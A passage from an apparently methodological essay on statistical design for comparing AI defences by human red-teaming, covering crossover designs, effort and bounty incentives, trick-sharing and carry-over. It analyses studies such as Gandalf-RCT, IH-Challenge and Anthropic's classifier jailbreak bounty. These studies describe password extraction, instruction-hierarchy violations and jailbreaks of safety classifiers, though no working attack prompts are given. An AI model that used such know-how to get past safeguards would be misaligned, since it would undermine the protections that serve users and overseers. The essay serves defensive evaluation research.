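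With four defences and two spells per person, there are 12 ordered pairs, such as A then B and B then A. If 12 red-teamers take one pair each, every defence faces six people, three of whom attack it first and three second. Only two people attack both A and B, but two others compare A with C and two more compare C with B. Adding those two differences gives an indirect estimate of A against B. Comparisons with D give another.

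For the same 12 people and the same variation as before, the standard error for the difference between any two of the four defences would be:

| Schedule | Spells per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, three people on each defence | 2 | 8.9 minutes |
| Incomplete blocks, two defences each | 2 | 4.2 minutes |
| Full crossover, all four defences | 4 | 2.4 minutes |

Incomplete blocks cut the standard error by more than half compared with the parallel design, for the same amount of work. The full crossover is more precise, but it takes twice as much work and needs each person for twice as long. Even with the same total of 24 spells, having six people attack all four defences would give a somewhat lower standard error, 3.5 minutes. The case for incomplete blocks is therefore mainly practical, although they also give each person fewer chances to carry tricks from one defence to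 another.

Indirect comparisons depend on each person's skill applying about equally to every defence. If some people are especially good at breaking C, their results add noise to the comparison of A with B, even though they never attacked both. Randomly assigning people to pairs of defences keeps this from systematically favouring one defence, but the standard errors in the table would still be too small.

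### Gandalf-RCT

Pfister and colleagues used both kinds of design in a public game. In Gandalf, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, and they move to a harder level when they succeed. A randomised version, Gandalf-RCT, ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 users. A session is one player's attempt at one level, however many prompts it takes. (An appendix gives slightly lower totals of 36,239 sessions and 15,402 users.)

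Level A has no defence, and level B adds a brief instruction to protect the password. Level C1 adds a word filter to level B's defence, C2 adds a second call to the model to check for a leak, and C3 uses a much longer and more detailed instruction. Level D combines the defences of C1, C2 and C3.

The game randomly assigned each player one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three setups: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards. Players kept the same model and setup throughout, so comparisons between models or setups have a parallel design. The game also randomised the order of the three middle levels for each player, so comparisons between those levels have a crossover design.

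At first, players had a 60% chance of receiving GPT-3.5 and a 10% chance of receiving GPT-4. On 23 October, the researchers checked which combinations were short of data and changed the chances to 25% for GPT-3.5 and 37.5% for each of the other models. They also began sending more players to the summarising and wizard setups.

Changing the odds is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but it means that GPT-4's players arrived later on average than GPT-3.5's. Any change in the players or the game over those weeks could then look like a difference between the models. For example, until 21 October a bug put a second, incorrect password into the general chatbot's instructions at level C3, and a larger share of GPT-3.5's players than GPT-4's would have met it. The researchers doubted that the bug mattered much but did not investigate. Comparing the models separately before and after 23 October, then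 averaging the two results, would remove most of this problem. The comparison between the middle levels doesn't have this problem, because every order remained equally likely throughout.

Players could also leave the trial for the ordinary game. Even when the site showed the trial to every visitor, only about 30% of all prompts went to the trial's levels. This brings back some of the problems of letting players choose. If people were more likely to leave after being assigned a difficult model, those who stayed on that model would be unusually persistent.

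### Who reaches the later levels

The larger problem is that the game let only players who passed level B try the middle levels, and passing B was easier with some models and setups than with others. In the general setup, 62.4% of players solved level B, 24.4% solved all three middle levels and 0.7% solved level D. In the summarising setup, the figures were 25.6%, 6.3% and 0.4%.

Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start of the game. By the middle levels, each group included only the players who had passed the earlier levels against their assigned model. Pfister and colleagues recognise this and say that they can compare models only on how much security a middle level adds to level B.

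The failure rates in the summarising setup suggest that even this is too optimistic. They show the share of players who tried a level and did not solve it:

| Model | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 64% | 43% | 80% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 55% | 88% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 75% |

C1 has the same instruction as B plus a filter, so the same person with the same practice should find it at least as hard. But with GPT-4o-mini, 81% of players failed B and only 55% failed C1. This is probably because only the best fifth of players reached C1, and they arrived with an attack that had already beaten the instruction. Subtracting one rate from the other would ignore this and imply that the filter made the system much weaker. Across all models and setups, C1 or C2 had a lower failure rate than B in seven of 18 comparisons.

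The filtering also makes it hard to compare models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 had similar failure rates at C1 (55% and 57%), but only 19% of GPT-4o-mini's players had passed B to reach that level, compared with 47% of GPT-4's. GPT-4o-mini was therefore probably stronger at C1.

Level D shows the same effect. Players had a lower failure rate on it than on C3 in six of the nine combinations of model and setup, even though it includes C3's defence and adds others. Only players who had already beaten all three middle levels could reach it.

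The paper's figures for level D also differ according to who counts as having tried it. The main text reports that 2.9% of players beat D in the general setup, but the failure rates in the appendix imply that about a fifth succeeded with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2.9% equals the share of all players who solved D (0.7%) divided by the share who had solved every middle level (24.4%), so it seems to include players who qualified for D but never attempted it. If so, most of those who qualified never sent a prompt at that level.

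Random order doesn't make the comparison between the middle levels fully fair either, because a player had to beat one to reach the next. In the general setup, C3 was the hardest of the three and much harder than C2, so players who reached C2 after beating C3 had passed a harder test than those who reached C3 after beating C2. The players who attempted C2 were therefore stronger on average, which would exaggerate the gap in difficulty between C2 and C3. Using only the first middle level that each player reached would avoid this but would discard data.

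Comparisons that include everyone who started are safer. The paper reports the average number of levels that players solved, including those who gave up early. With GPT-3.5, the average was 1.95 in the general setup and 1.27 in the summarising setup, and the summarising setup was also harder with the other two models. This is fairly good evidence that the summarising setup was harder to attack, though players who left for the ordinary game remain a concern.

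A researcher who pays red-teamers can avoid most of this filtering by moving them to the next defence after a set time, whether or not they have succeeded, as Redwood did each day. Some red-teamers will then spend all their time on a defence without breaking it, and those hours still belong in the total.

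## Equalising effort and incentives

Random assignment gives each defence comparable attackers, but the comparison still fails if those attackers work longer or try harder on one defence than on another. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that time limits varied from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organisers offered fixed pay, some offered prizes, and some appealed to people's wish to make AI safer.

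Any of these arrangements can work within a single study if every defence gets the same treatment. But the researcher can equalise working time, the number of attempts or the number of successful breaks, and this choice can change which defence looks stronger.

### Equal time and equal numbers of breaks

According to a footnote in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Redwood equalised time instead of the number of snippets because equal numbers could bias the measurement if contractors differ in which classifiers they find hard. The footnote includes no derivation, but one takes only a few lines.

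Suppose there are $n$ red-teamers, and red-teamer $i$ breaks defence $d$ at a steady rate of $r_i(d)$ breaks an hour. If everyone works for $T$ hours, the total time is $nT$ and the expected number of breaks is $T\sum_i r_i(d)$. The time per break is then

$$\frac{nT}{T\sum_i r_i(d)} = \frac{1}{\bar{r}(d)}$$

which is one over the average rate. Now suppose that everyone works until they have made $k$ breaks. Red-teamer $i$ needs about $k/r_i(d)$ hours, so the time per break is

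$$\frac{\sum_i k/r_i(d)}{nk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i(d)}$$

which is the average of the individual times. A small example shows how much this can matter:

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer A | 6 breaks an hour | 3 breaks an hour |
| Red-teamer B | 2 breaks an hour | 3 breaks an hour |
| Time per break, equal time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per break, equal quotas | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

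If red-teamers A and B each spend an hour on each classifier, together they break X eight times and Y six times. If each must instead find the same number of breaks, B accounts for three quarters of the time spent on X, because B needs 30 minutes per break and A needs 10. Equal quotas therefore give extra weight to the slower person, who is B on X.

If A had been twice as fast as B on both defences, the quota would have lengthened the two times by the same proportion and left their ratio unchanged. The problem arises only when people differ in which defence they find easier, which is the condition in the footnote.

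Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Equal time estimates what a team with a fixed budget would achieve, and this team would find more breaks of X than of Y in any given week. Equal quotas estimate how long the average member would need for one break, which is 20 minutes for both X and Y. It makes sense to call the second figure biased only if the researcher wants the first. In most safety comparisons the researcher probably does, because a developer has more to fear from the few people who are fast than from the many who are slow.

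Setting a quota for each defence without fixing who fills it is worse. Suppose the researcher needs 12 breaks of each defence and takes them from whoever is available. If A supplies all the breaks of X and B all the breaks of Y, X takes 10 minutes per break and Y takes 20. If they swap, X takes 30 minutes and Y still takes 20. The result depends on who attacked which defence, which is the confounding that random assignment was supposed to remove.

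Quotas also have a practical drawback, because a red-teamer who can't break a defence never finishes. The researcher eventually has to stop them, and leaving them out would discard evidence that the defence is strong. Under equal time, their hours still count even if they find no breaks. Adding a third red-teamer who never breaks X would raise X's time per break from 15 minutes to 22.5, while the average under a quota would be infinite.

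Even when every defence gets equal testing time, the length of the test can change the ranking, because breaks rarely come at a steady rate. Suppose defence X takes six hours to break, after which the same trick works again every five minutes, while defence Y takes an hour for every break. A two-hour test would produce two breaks of Y and none of X, but an eight-hour test would produce eight of Y and 25 of X. A researcher who cares about the first break should therefore record when it happened as well as the total number of breaks. The test should also last at least as long as a serious attacker would be willing to spend.

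### Equal attempts

Holding the number of attempts equal makes sense when attackers are limited by how many attempts they get. For example, a company might close an account after a certain number of blocked requests, and would then want to know how often a defence fails before an attacker reaches that limit.

A limit on attempts may not equalise effort, because attempts can take very different amounts of work. One red-teamer may spend an hour on a single message, while another sends 60 small variations in the same hour. The limit also pushes people to spend longer on each attempt, so the result may not apply to attackers who can try as often as they like. Success rates per attempt can also hide differences in working time. If two defences have the same rate but one requires ten minutes of thought before each attempt and the other requires one, the first takes an attacker far longer to break.

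If researchers count the share of tasks that end in success, unequal attempts distort the comparison directly. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 33 attempts have a 28% chance of producing at least one success, and 52 attempts have a 41% chance. Two equally strong defences would therefore appear to differ by 13 percentage points if one faced 33 attempts and the other 52. People learn from failed attempts, so this calculation is only a rough guide to human red-teaming, but more attempts still make a defence look weaker.

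Published comparisons of automated attacks have made much larger errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new method scored 89% with 392 chances to produce a harmful reply to each request, while an established method scored 31% with one chance. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study, which took one reply to each of the same requests, reported 31%. The studies used different automated judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repetition probably explains most of the gap.

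### The *IH-Challenge* study

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* compared GPT-5-Mini with its two hardened versions without fixing working time or the number of attempts. Workers tried to make a model violate an instruction of higher priority than their own, such as one to keep a PIN secret or to reply only in a certain format.

The 19 types of task and three defences made 57 combinations. Each worker received ten, all with different types of task. A worker who had extracted a PIN from one defence therefore couldn't repeat the attack on the same task with another defence, though a more general trick could still carry over. The workers lived across the United States, and their education ranged from high school to PhD, with about half holding a bachelor's degree.

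OpenAI's researchers do not say how they assigned workers to combinations, so the study can't be counted as randomised. They also do not say whether workers knew which defence they were attacking. The results cover 271 tasks against GPT-5-Mini, 265 against GPT-5-Mini-R and 268 against the monitored version. The nearly equal totals suggest a deliberate plan, but not necessarily a random one.

The totals also add up to only 804, but 127 workers with ten combinations each would make 1,270. The paper does not explain the difference. If the missing tasks were ones that workers abandoned as hopeless, the reported success rates are too high, probably most so for the strongest defence.

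The success rates of 36.2%, 11.7% and 7.1% correspond to about 98, 31 and 19 successful tasks. The gap between the first two rates is too large to be explained by chance or modest differences in effort. The benefit of adding the monitor is much less certain, because the difference of 4.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5 points. That margin assumes that all tasks are independent, but tasks by the same worker are not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

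OpenAI's researchers read the extra attempts against the two hardened versions as greater effort, but workers may have stopped once they succeeded. The paper does not say whether they had to stop, but they earned the bonus described below for succeeding at a combination, and the paper does not mention extra money for succeeding at the same one twice.

A simple model can separate persistence from stopping on success. Suppose workers stop when they succeed and otherwise give up after $K$ attempts, with the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt. If a share $S$ of tasks ends in success, the average number of attempts is $S/p$, so the reported success share and average number of attempts determine both $p$ and $K$. At the opposite extreme, every success came almost immediately, and workers who failed made nearly all the attempts.

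| Defence | Average attempts | Attempts before giving up, constant chance | Attempts before giving up, immediate successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 41 | 51 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 56 | 59 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 43 | 45 | 46 |

Workers therefore seem to have persisted 15% to 40% longer against GPT-5-Mini-R than against GPT-5-Mini, rather than the 60% longer that the raw averages suggest. There is no clear sign of extra effort against the monitored version. It was the hardest defence to break, yet it drew fewer attempts than GPT-5-Mini-R alone, so workers may have become discouraged. It is hard to say more without knowing the hours worked or how attempts were spread between workers.

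This uneven effort probably does not change the main result. Under the constant-chance model, a limit of 40 attempts on every defence would give success rates of about 36%, 9% and 6%. GPT-5-Mini-R would look slightly stronger than in the reported figures, and the monitor would seem to add less.

The paper reports success rates per attempt of 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, but dividing the share of successful tasks by the average number of attempts gives 1.1%, 0.22% and 0.16%. Rounding can explain only the last difference. The researchers may have calculated a rate for each task and averaged those, which gives a lot of weight to quick successes. Or some workers may have submitted several successful attacks on the same task, in which case not everyone stopped after succeeding. By division, GPT-5-Mini-R is about five times as hard to break per attempt as GPT-5-Mini, but by the reported rates it is a little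 under four times as hard.

### Paying for breaks

Red-teamers who spend equal hours on each defence may not put equal effort into each. An hourly wage gives them no reason to prefer one defence, but it also gives them little reason to persist with a difficult one. Redwood could not report what its contractors earned per hour because it hired them through another company. The missing figure matters less than it would in a parallel design, since the same contractors attacked all four classifiers.

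A fixed prize for each break rewards success, but it makes the weaker defence more profitable to attack. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, the bonus for fooling a model was worth about $0.20 per set of five questions against BERT and $0.26 against ELECTRA, a small difference. But if the prize is large and almost nobody breaks the defence, red-teamers may reasonably decide not to bother, and the defence will look even stronger.

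*IH-Challenge* used a shared bounty on top of base pay. For every worker assigned to a combination, OpenAI added $30 to a pool, which the workers who succeeded split. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the pool was usually $510. If six workers succeeded, each would get $85.

This keeps the expected reward closer to equal across defences. The table below compares it with a fixed $100 prize, assuming that each of 17 workers has the average chance of success for that defence and that nobody receives the money if they all fail.

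| Defence | Expected reward, $100 prize | Expected reward, shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | $36 | $30 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | $12 | $26 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | $7 | $21 |

With the fixed prize, attacking GPT-5-Mini is about five times as profitable as attacking the monitored version, compared with about 1.4 times with the pool. The remaining gap comes from pools that nobody wins, and it would be larger if some types of task were nearly impossible. Paying unclaimed money to everyone who had tried would narrow the gap in income but not reward effort.

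The expected reward is also only an average. A worker who dislikes risk may prefer a good chance of $85 to a small chance of $510, and a worker who has failed 40 times may conclude that success is impossible. The pool therefore makes incentives more equal but does not ensure equal effort. Workers made fewer attempts against the monitored version than against GPT-5-Mini-R alone, which is consistent with unequal effort.

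### Sharing tricks

The shared bounty was also meant to discourage workers from telling one another what worked. OpenAI's researchers worried that sharing would lead them to overestimate what individuals could do. Sharing also undermines the comparison between defences, even when assignment is random.

Suppose two defences are equally strong, ten people attack each, and each person has a 10% chance of finding a working trick alone. If nobody shares what they find, about one person will break each defence, and a large difference between the two is unlikely. If everyone attacking the same defence shares everything, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten finds a trick and all ten succeed; otherwise, none do. About 45% of the time, one defence will be broken by all ten of its attackers and the other by none.

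A researcher who counted the 20 people as independent results would see overwhelming evidence of a difference between two identical defences, when there were only two independent results, one for each group. The notation $Y_i(d)$ obscures this problem because it represents a red-teamer's result as depending only on the defence that person attacks. When red-teamers share their findings, each result also depends on what everybody else has found.

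Sharing tricks between people attacking different defences causes a different error, which is to understate the gap between the defences. If a trick found on the weaker defence also works on the stronger one, the people attacking the stronger one can use it without having to find it themselves. The stronger defence then looks weaker than it would against people working alone.

The pool discourages sharing because another winner reduces everyone's payment. A sole winner who helps one colleague on the same combination loses $255. But helping someone on a different combination costs nothing, even if it involves the same type of task on another defence, so the pool does little to prevent tricks from spreading between defences.

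Workers could also profit from swapping successful attacks. Suppose two people have each succeeded on a combination where the other has failed, and each combination has five winners. Each person earns $102. If they swap attacks, both combinations have six winners and each of the two earns $170, mostly at the expense of the other winners. If both had been sole winners, swapping would not have changed their income. The incentive to swap is therefore greatest on easy combinations, where extra successes would make a weak defence look even weaker. There is no evidence that this happened in *IH-Challenge*, and remote workers may have had no way to contact one another.

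A researcher can reduce the risk of red-teamers sharing attacks by keeping them out of shared chat channels and checking submissions for near-identical attacks. Red-teamers may work better together in practice, in which case the researcher can randomly assign whole teams to defences and treat each team as a single participant. The study then measures what a team can do, but it needs many more people.

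### Measuring effort after the event

Researchers who have not fixed effort in advance often try to correct for it by dividing the number of breaks by the hours or queries spent, which requires recording effort separately for each defence. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests turning text into an image as protection against hidden instructions, reports that seven experts spent 144 hours on attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. The experts could test their attacks with either text or images, and the 144 hours cover both. If one form had fewer breaks, the total alone can't show whether that form was stronger or the experts spent less time on it. The researchers also pooled attacks from people and automated methods and replayed them in both forms, which tests each form against the same attacks but doesn't show how the experts divided their time.

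*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports separate counts for four systems. The systems received different amounts of red-teaming, so Anthropic's researchers mainly report high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of the eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table gives the same rates per million queries.

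| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, which checks requests and replies separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each reply alongside its request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage system, with a cheaper classifier as a first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production system, with an even cheaper first check | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

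Anthropic counted queries only from people whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, because some people might have been using the free access for purposes other than red-teaming. Counting thousands of ordinary questions would make a system look hard to break.

But the refusal rate depends on the classifier as well as the user. Suppose a user sends 1,000 queries and one classifier refuses 60, which puts the user above the threshold, so all 1,000 queries count. If another classifier would have refused only 40 of the same queries, none would count. The second classifier would then have a smaller query total and a higher vulnerability rate, even with the same number of breaks. The filter therefore tends to favour classifiers that refuse more.

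The filter may also exclude queries from some of the best attackers. If someone finds a way past the classifier and keeps using it, their refusal rate will fall and could drop below 5%. The paper describes applying the filter only to queries, so the vulnerability that person found would presumably still count even though their queries were excluded.

The effect is probably modest. The four systems refused between 0.04% and 0.07% of ordinary production traffic, so a threshold of 5% should exclude almost everyone doing ordinary work. Most people trying to extract forbidden answers were probably refused much more often than 5% of the time. The filter is a problem only for users near the threshold, and the paper does not report how many there were. Anthropic could check this by recalculating the rates with thresholds of 2% and 10%. A better filter would run one fixed classifier over the queries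 from all four campaigns, so that the same behaviour counted as red-teaming whichever system the person had attacked.

A query also did not represent the same amount of effort in every campaign. Before testing the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic made several changes:

- Access no longer used up credits, which may have encouraged people to send more queries with less thought. This would lower the vulnerability rate.
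- Red-teamers received sample questions and the scoring criteria, which improved their submissions. This would raise the rate.
- The maximum reward rose to $35,000, with more money for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. People may therefore have been less willing to submit an attack that answered only six, even though it would have counted.
- Four of the eight questions were new.

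Experiments by Feffer and colleagues support the concern about sample questions. The researchers adapted instructions from five real exercises with people and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Because the attacker was an AI system, the size of the effect on people is unknown. Still, it seems unwise to change the instructions halfway through a comparison.

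Because of Anthropic's changes, the fairest comparisons are within each pair of campaigns, between the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, and between the two-stage system and the production system. Neither pair provides much data. If the first two systems had been equally hard to break per query, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the pair's 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Under the same assumption for the second pair, a result at least as favourable to the production system would occur about half the time.

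Anthropic estimated from access logs that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, so the time per break was 1,736 hours, but the person who found it reported spending 30 hours. Both figures are useful, but the second leaves out everyone who failed and relies on that person's own estimate, whereas Redwood's contractors clocked in and out. The paper compares systems by these reported discovery times as well as by query rates, and the two measures sometimes give different results. The two-stage system and the exchange classifier had almost the same rate per query, but successful attackers needed less time on average against the two-stage system.

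Dividing by total effort also assumes that 100 hours from one person are worth the same as one hour from each of 100 people. This is unlikely for universal jailbreaks, which took days of work. If 60 people had each spent 29 hours on the production system, the total would have been about the same, but nobody would have had time to finish a 30-hour attack. Tools matter too. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Two defences have faced equal effort only if the hours were divided similarly among people with similar tools.

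## Learning and carry-over between systems

Red-teamers learn as they work, so even if they spend equal time on every defence, they attack the last one knowing more than they did at the first. Some of that knowledge comes from attacking the earlier defences.

### Three kinds of learning

General skill helps against every defence. Redwood's contractors probably got quicker at using the editing tool and at predicting what labellers would accept as an injury, which would have helped against whichever classifier they attacked next. A defence-specific trick, such as using a phrase that one classifier happens to treat as harmless, works against only that defence, while a transferable trick also works against related ones. Hinting at an injury instead of describing it may have transferred between Redwood's four classifiers, since Redwood trained them all from the same base model and mostly on the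 same stories. In Gandalf-RCT, players who passed level B already had an attack that beat the instruction they met again in level C1.

In a crossover design, each red-teamer attacks several classifiers in turn. Their general skill improves as they go, but this effect cancels out if every classifier gets an equal share of early and late periods. Tricks that work on only one classifier should count towards its result, because a real attacker would look for them too. Tricks that transfer between classifiers are a problem, because a classifier's result then depends on which ones the red-teamers attacked before it.

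Researchers often confuse practice with carry-over, which matters because balancing the order deals only with practice. Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 38 papers with crossover experiments on programmers. Only two mentioned carry-over, and both mistook it for learning or fatigue. None included it in the analysis or discussed it as a threat to the result. A 2024 follow-up review with the same main title covered 67 later experiments and found that about 3% modelled carry-over, although more than a third dealt properly with changes over time.

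Carry-over can also worsen performance. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers who knew Java also had to use Scala, which was new to them. Those who started with Scala might have got stuck and begun the Java task discouraged. A red-teamer who has just spent a day failing against a strong classifier could easily react the same way.

### How long to spend on each defence

Redwood's one-day spells gave contractors more time to learn tricks specific to one classifier than switching after every rewrite would have done.

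Older work on computer security suggests that learning to attack a system takes time. Jonsson and Olovsson invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did. In *Security intrusion process* (1997), they propose that an attack has a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. They expect few successes during the learning phase, most of them by luck. Their companion paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), bases a similar three-phase model on data from several such experiments. The phases are a hypothesis about break-ins to computer systems, so they may not fit attacks on a text classifier. But if red-teamers go through similar phases, a test that gives them very short spells on each classifier would mostly measure the learning phase.

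Suppose classifiers P and Q both take 26 minutes per break at first, but P has a weakness that Q lacks and that takes two hours to find. Once a red-teamer has found it, breaking P takes 10 minutes. Given an eight-hour day on each classifier, the red-teamer would break P about 41 times and Q about 18 times, averaging 12 minutes per break for P and 26 for Q. If the red-teamer had to switch classifiers after every break and never found the weakness, P and Q would look equally strong.

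Frequent switching between classifiers would have made such a weakness especially hard to find in Redwood's experiment. A contractor who found a phrasing that worked would usually have seen it fail on the next story, without knowing that the classifier had changed. They would reasonably have attributed the success to luck and kept to tricks that worked on all four classifiers. Someone attacking a deployed chatbot can work on the same classifier for weeks, so results from frequent switching would understate what such an attacker can do.

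The drawback of long spells is that a contractor's bad day affects only one classifier. At 13 to 26 minutes per break, a contractor could complete roughly 18 to 37 breaks in an eight-hour day, and switching classifiers after each one would have spread a bad day across all four. Vegas and colleagues also warn that participants may compare notes between periods, and overnight gaps make this easier.

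A day was probably a good compromise for Redwood's classifiers, but it would be far too short for the strongest modern systems. The only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system, for example, reportedly took 30 hours to find.

### The two-period crossover model

In the earlier two-spell crossover, half the red-teamers start with A and half with B. Allowing for carry-over adds one term to the model for time per break, in the second spell only:

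$$y_{i1} = \mu_d + \pi_1 + u_i + \varepsilon_{i1}$$

$$y_{i2} = \mu_d + \pi_2 + \lambda_{d'} + u_i + \varepsilon_{i2}$$

The new term $\lambda_{d'}$ is the carry-over from the previous defence, $d'$. It is negative if the earlier work saves time. The other terms still stand for the defence, the spell, the person and the remaining variation.

The usual estimate takes each person's time on B minus their time on A, averages this within each group, and then averages the two groups. For people who start with A, the expected difference is

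$$(\mu_B - \mu_A) + (\pi_2 - \pi_1) + \lambda_A$$

and for people who start with B, it is

$$(\mu_B - \mu_A) - (\pi_2 - \pi_1) - \lambda_B$$

The practice terms cancel in the average, which leaves

$$(\mu_B - \mu_A) - \frac{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}{2}$$

The estimate is therefore the true difference minus half the difference in carry-over. If red-teamers learn equally useful lessons from the two defences, carry-over does not bias the estimate, because it has the same effect as practice.

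Suppose a baseline classifier takes 13 minutes to break and a hardened one takes 26, without carry-over. Assume also that practice on the hardened classifier saves 4 minutes per break on the baseline, that practice on the baseline does not help against the hardened classifier, and that general skill stays constant.

| Order | Time on baseline | Time on hardened classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
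| Baseline first | 13 minutes | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Hardened classifier first | 9 minutes | 26 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average | 11 minutes | 26 minutes | 15 minutes |

The estimated gap is 15 minutes rather than 13, and the hardened classifier appears to take 2.4 times as long to break as the baseline, rather than twice as long. Adding red-teamers would not correct this error, because it comes from the design. If a day on the hardened classifier instead discouraged people, so that each break on the baseline took them 4 minutes longer, the estimated gap would be 11 minutes.

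Repeating the cycle makes the error larger if the tricks last. Suppose people alternate between the two classifiers for six days, and everyone who has faced the hardened classifier then takes 9 minutes on the baseline. People take longer on the baseline only if they start with it, and only on their first day. The baseline's average falls to 9.7 minutes and the gap grows to 16.3 minutes. With enough days, the gap would approach 17 minutes.

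For some purposes, 17 minutes would be the right answer, because it is the true gap for attackers who have already practised on the hardened classifier. The gap for newcomers is 13 minutes. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines a separate effect for every possible history of earlier treatments. With two treatments, there are three such effects over two periods and 16,383 over 14 periods. No experiment could estimate that many, so researchers have to assume that most of the history doesn't matter.

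The size of the error also depends on whether the researcher reports a difference or a ratio. If practice on either classifier cut the time needed on the other by 30%, the averages would be about 11 and 22 minutes. The difference would be 2 minutes too small, but the ratio would still be exactly two.

### Whether carry-over affected Redwood's result

Redwood did not measure carry-over, but when it replayed attacks, those written against the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones, and mostly not the reverse. If contractors' tactics transferred in the same way as their finished texts, a day on the final classifier would have helped them against the baseline more than a day on the baseline would have helped them against the final classifier. This inference matches the worked case, and would mean that the doubling of the time per break was somewhat exaggerated.

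The schedule gave any such effect ample opportunity to occur. Contractors worked through all four classifiers in their first four days, so they had already attacked the final one when the remaining ten days began. Most of their time on the baseline therefore came after they had learned what worked against the final classifier.

The effect seems to have been small. Replay reuses a finished text, whereas contractors had to apply a tactic to a new story each time, which was much of the work. Contractors who had just worked on the final classifier may also have kept using elaborate methods that the baseline did not require, which would have slowed them down. Carry-over seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because practice on the final classifier would have had to halve the time on the baseline, from 26 minutes to 13, without any comparable benefit in the other direction.

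The effect of experience from before the test is harder to rule out. If the same contractors had written the rewrites used for training, they would already have known tactics that worked on earlier classifiers and that the final classifier was trained to resist. Randomising the order can't remove this advantage, because all of them would have had it from the start. New red-teamers might have found the baseline harder to beat than Redwood's contractors did, which would have made the gap between the baseline and the final classifier smaller.

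### Attacks on obfuscated code

The closest older parallel to Redwood's experiment comes from software protection. Companies sometimes obfuscate a program, making its code hard to understand without changing what it does, so that users can't easily tamper with it. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation techniques* (2013), Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues had 74 students attack obfuscated and unobfuscated programs in five experiments.

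The students attacked a car-racing game and a chat program, each just over 1,000 lines of code. They answered two questions about how the program worked, then made two changes to it, such as giving the car unlimited fuel. Ceccato and colleagues ran automated tests to check whether the changes worked.

Each student attacked two programs, each with a different kind of protection, in separate two-hour sessions. Four groups covered the possible combinations of program, protection and order. Because the programs differed, a student who had found the fuel counter in the first session could not look for it again in the second. This prevented the most obvious form of carry-over, but students could still reuse general tactics for reading obfuscated code.

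Three of the experiments compared unprotected code with one of two techniques. Renaming replaces meaningful names in the code with random ones. Opaque predicates add false branches that never run but are hard to recognise as false. The results for the changes were:

| Students | Protection | Changes that worked, unprotected | Changes that worked, protected | Average time, unprotected | Average time, protected |
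|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| 22 PhD | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

The average times include only successful attempts, so they leave out the time people lost to renaming in failed attempts. Counting all the time spent, the master's students in the first row made 0.11 successful changes per minute on unprotected code and 0.03 on renamed code. The rates differ almost fourfold, although successful attempts took only 1.3 times as long on renamed code. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016), which reports a later experiment, also measured successful attacks per unit of time and found that a method of obscuring a program's data cut the rate to about a sixth.

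The other two experiments in the 2013 paper compared the techniques directly, with 13 students each. In one, undergraduates made only two successful changes in 38 attempts. The task was so hard for them that the results provide almost no evidence about which defence is stronger.

Ceccato and colleagues also looked for learning between sessions. Students answered questions about how the program worked more efficiently in the second session (P = 0.03), and the improvement was large on unprotected code but very small on obfuscated code (P = 0.05). They conclude that obfuscation limits how much attackers can reuse what they have learned. When students had to change the programs, there was no clear improvement between sessions and no clear difference in improvement between the two types of code.

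But the result has another explanation. Everyone switched between obfuscated and unprotected code after the first session, so those who attacked unprotected code second had all practised on obfuscated code. Practice may help only when the next program is easy to read, as Ceccato and colleagues believe, or obfuscated code may be better training. The second explanation matches the worked case, where practice on the harder target helps with the easier one but not the reverse.

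The data can't separate these explanations. Vegas and colleagues point out that a crossover with only the orders AB and BA always has this limitation. A faulty tool on the first day would also produce the same pattern if it mainly slowed work on the harder defence.

### What the remedies cost

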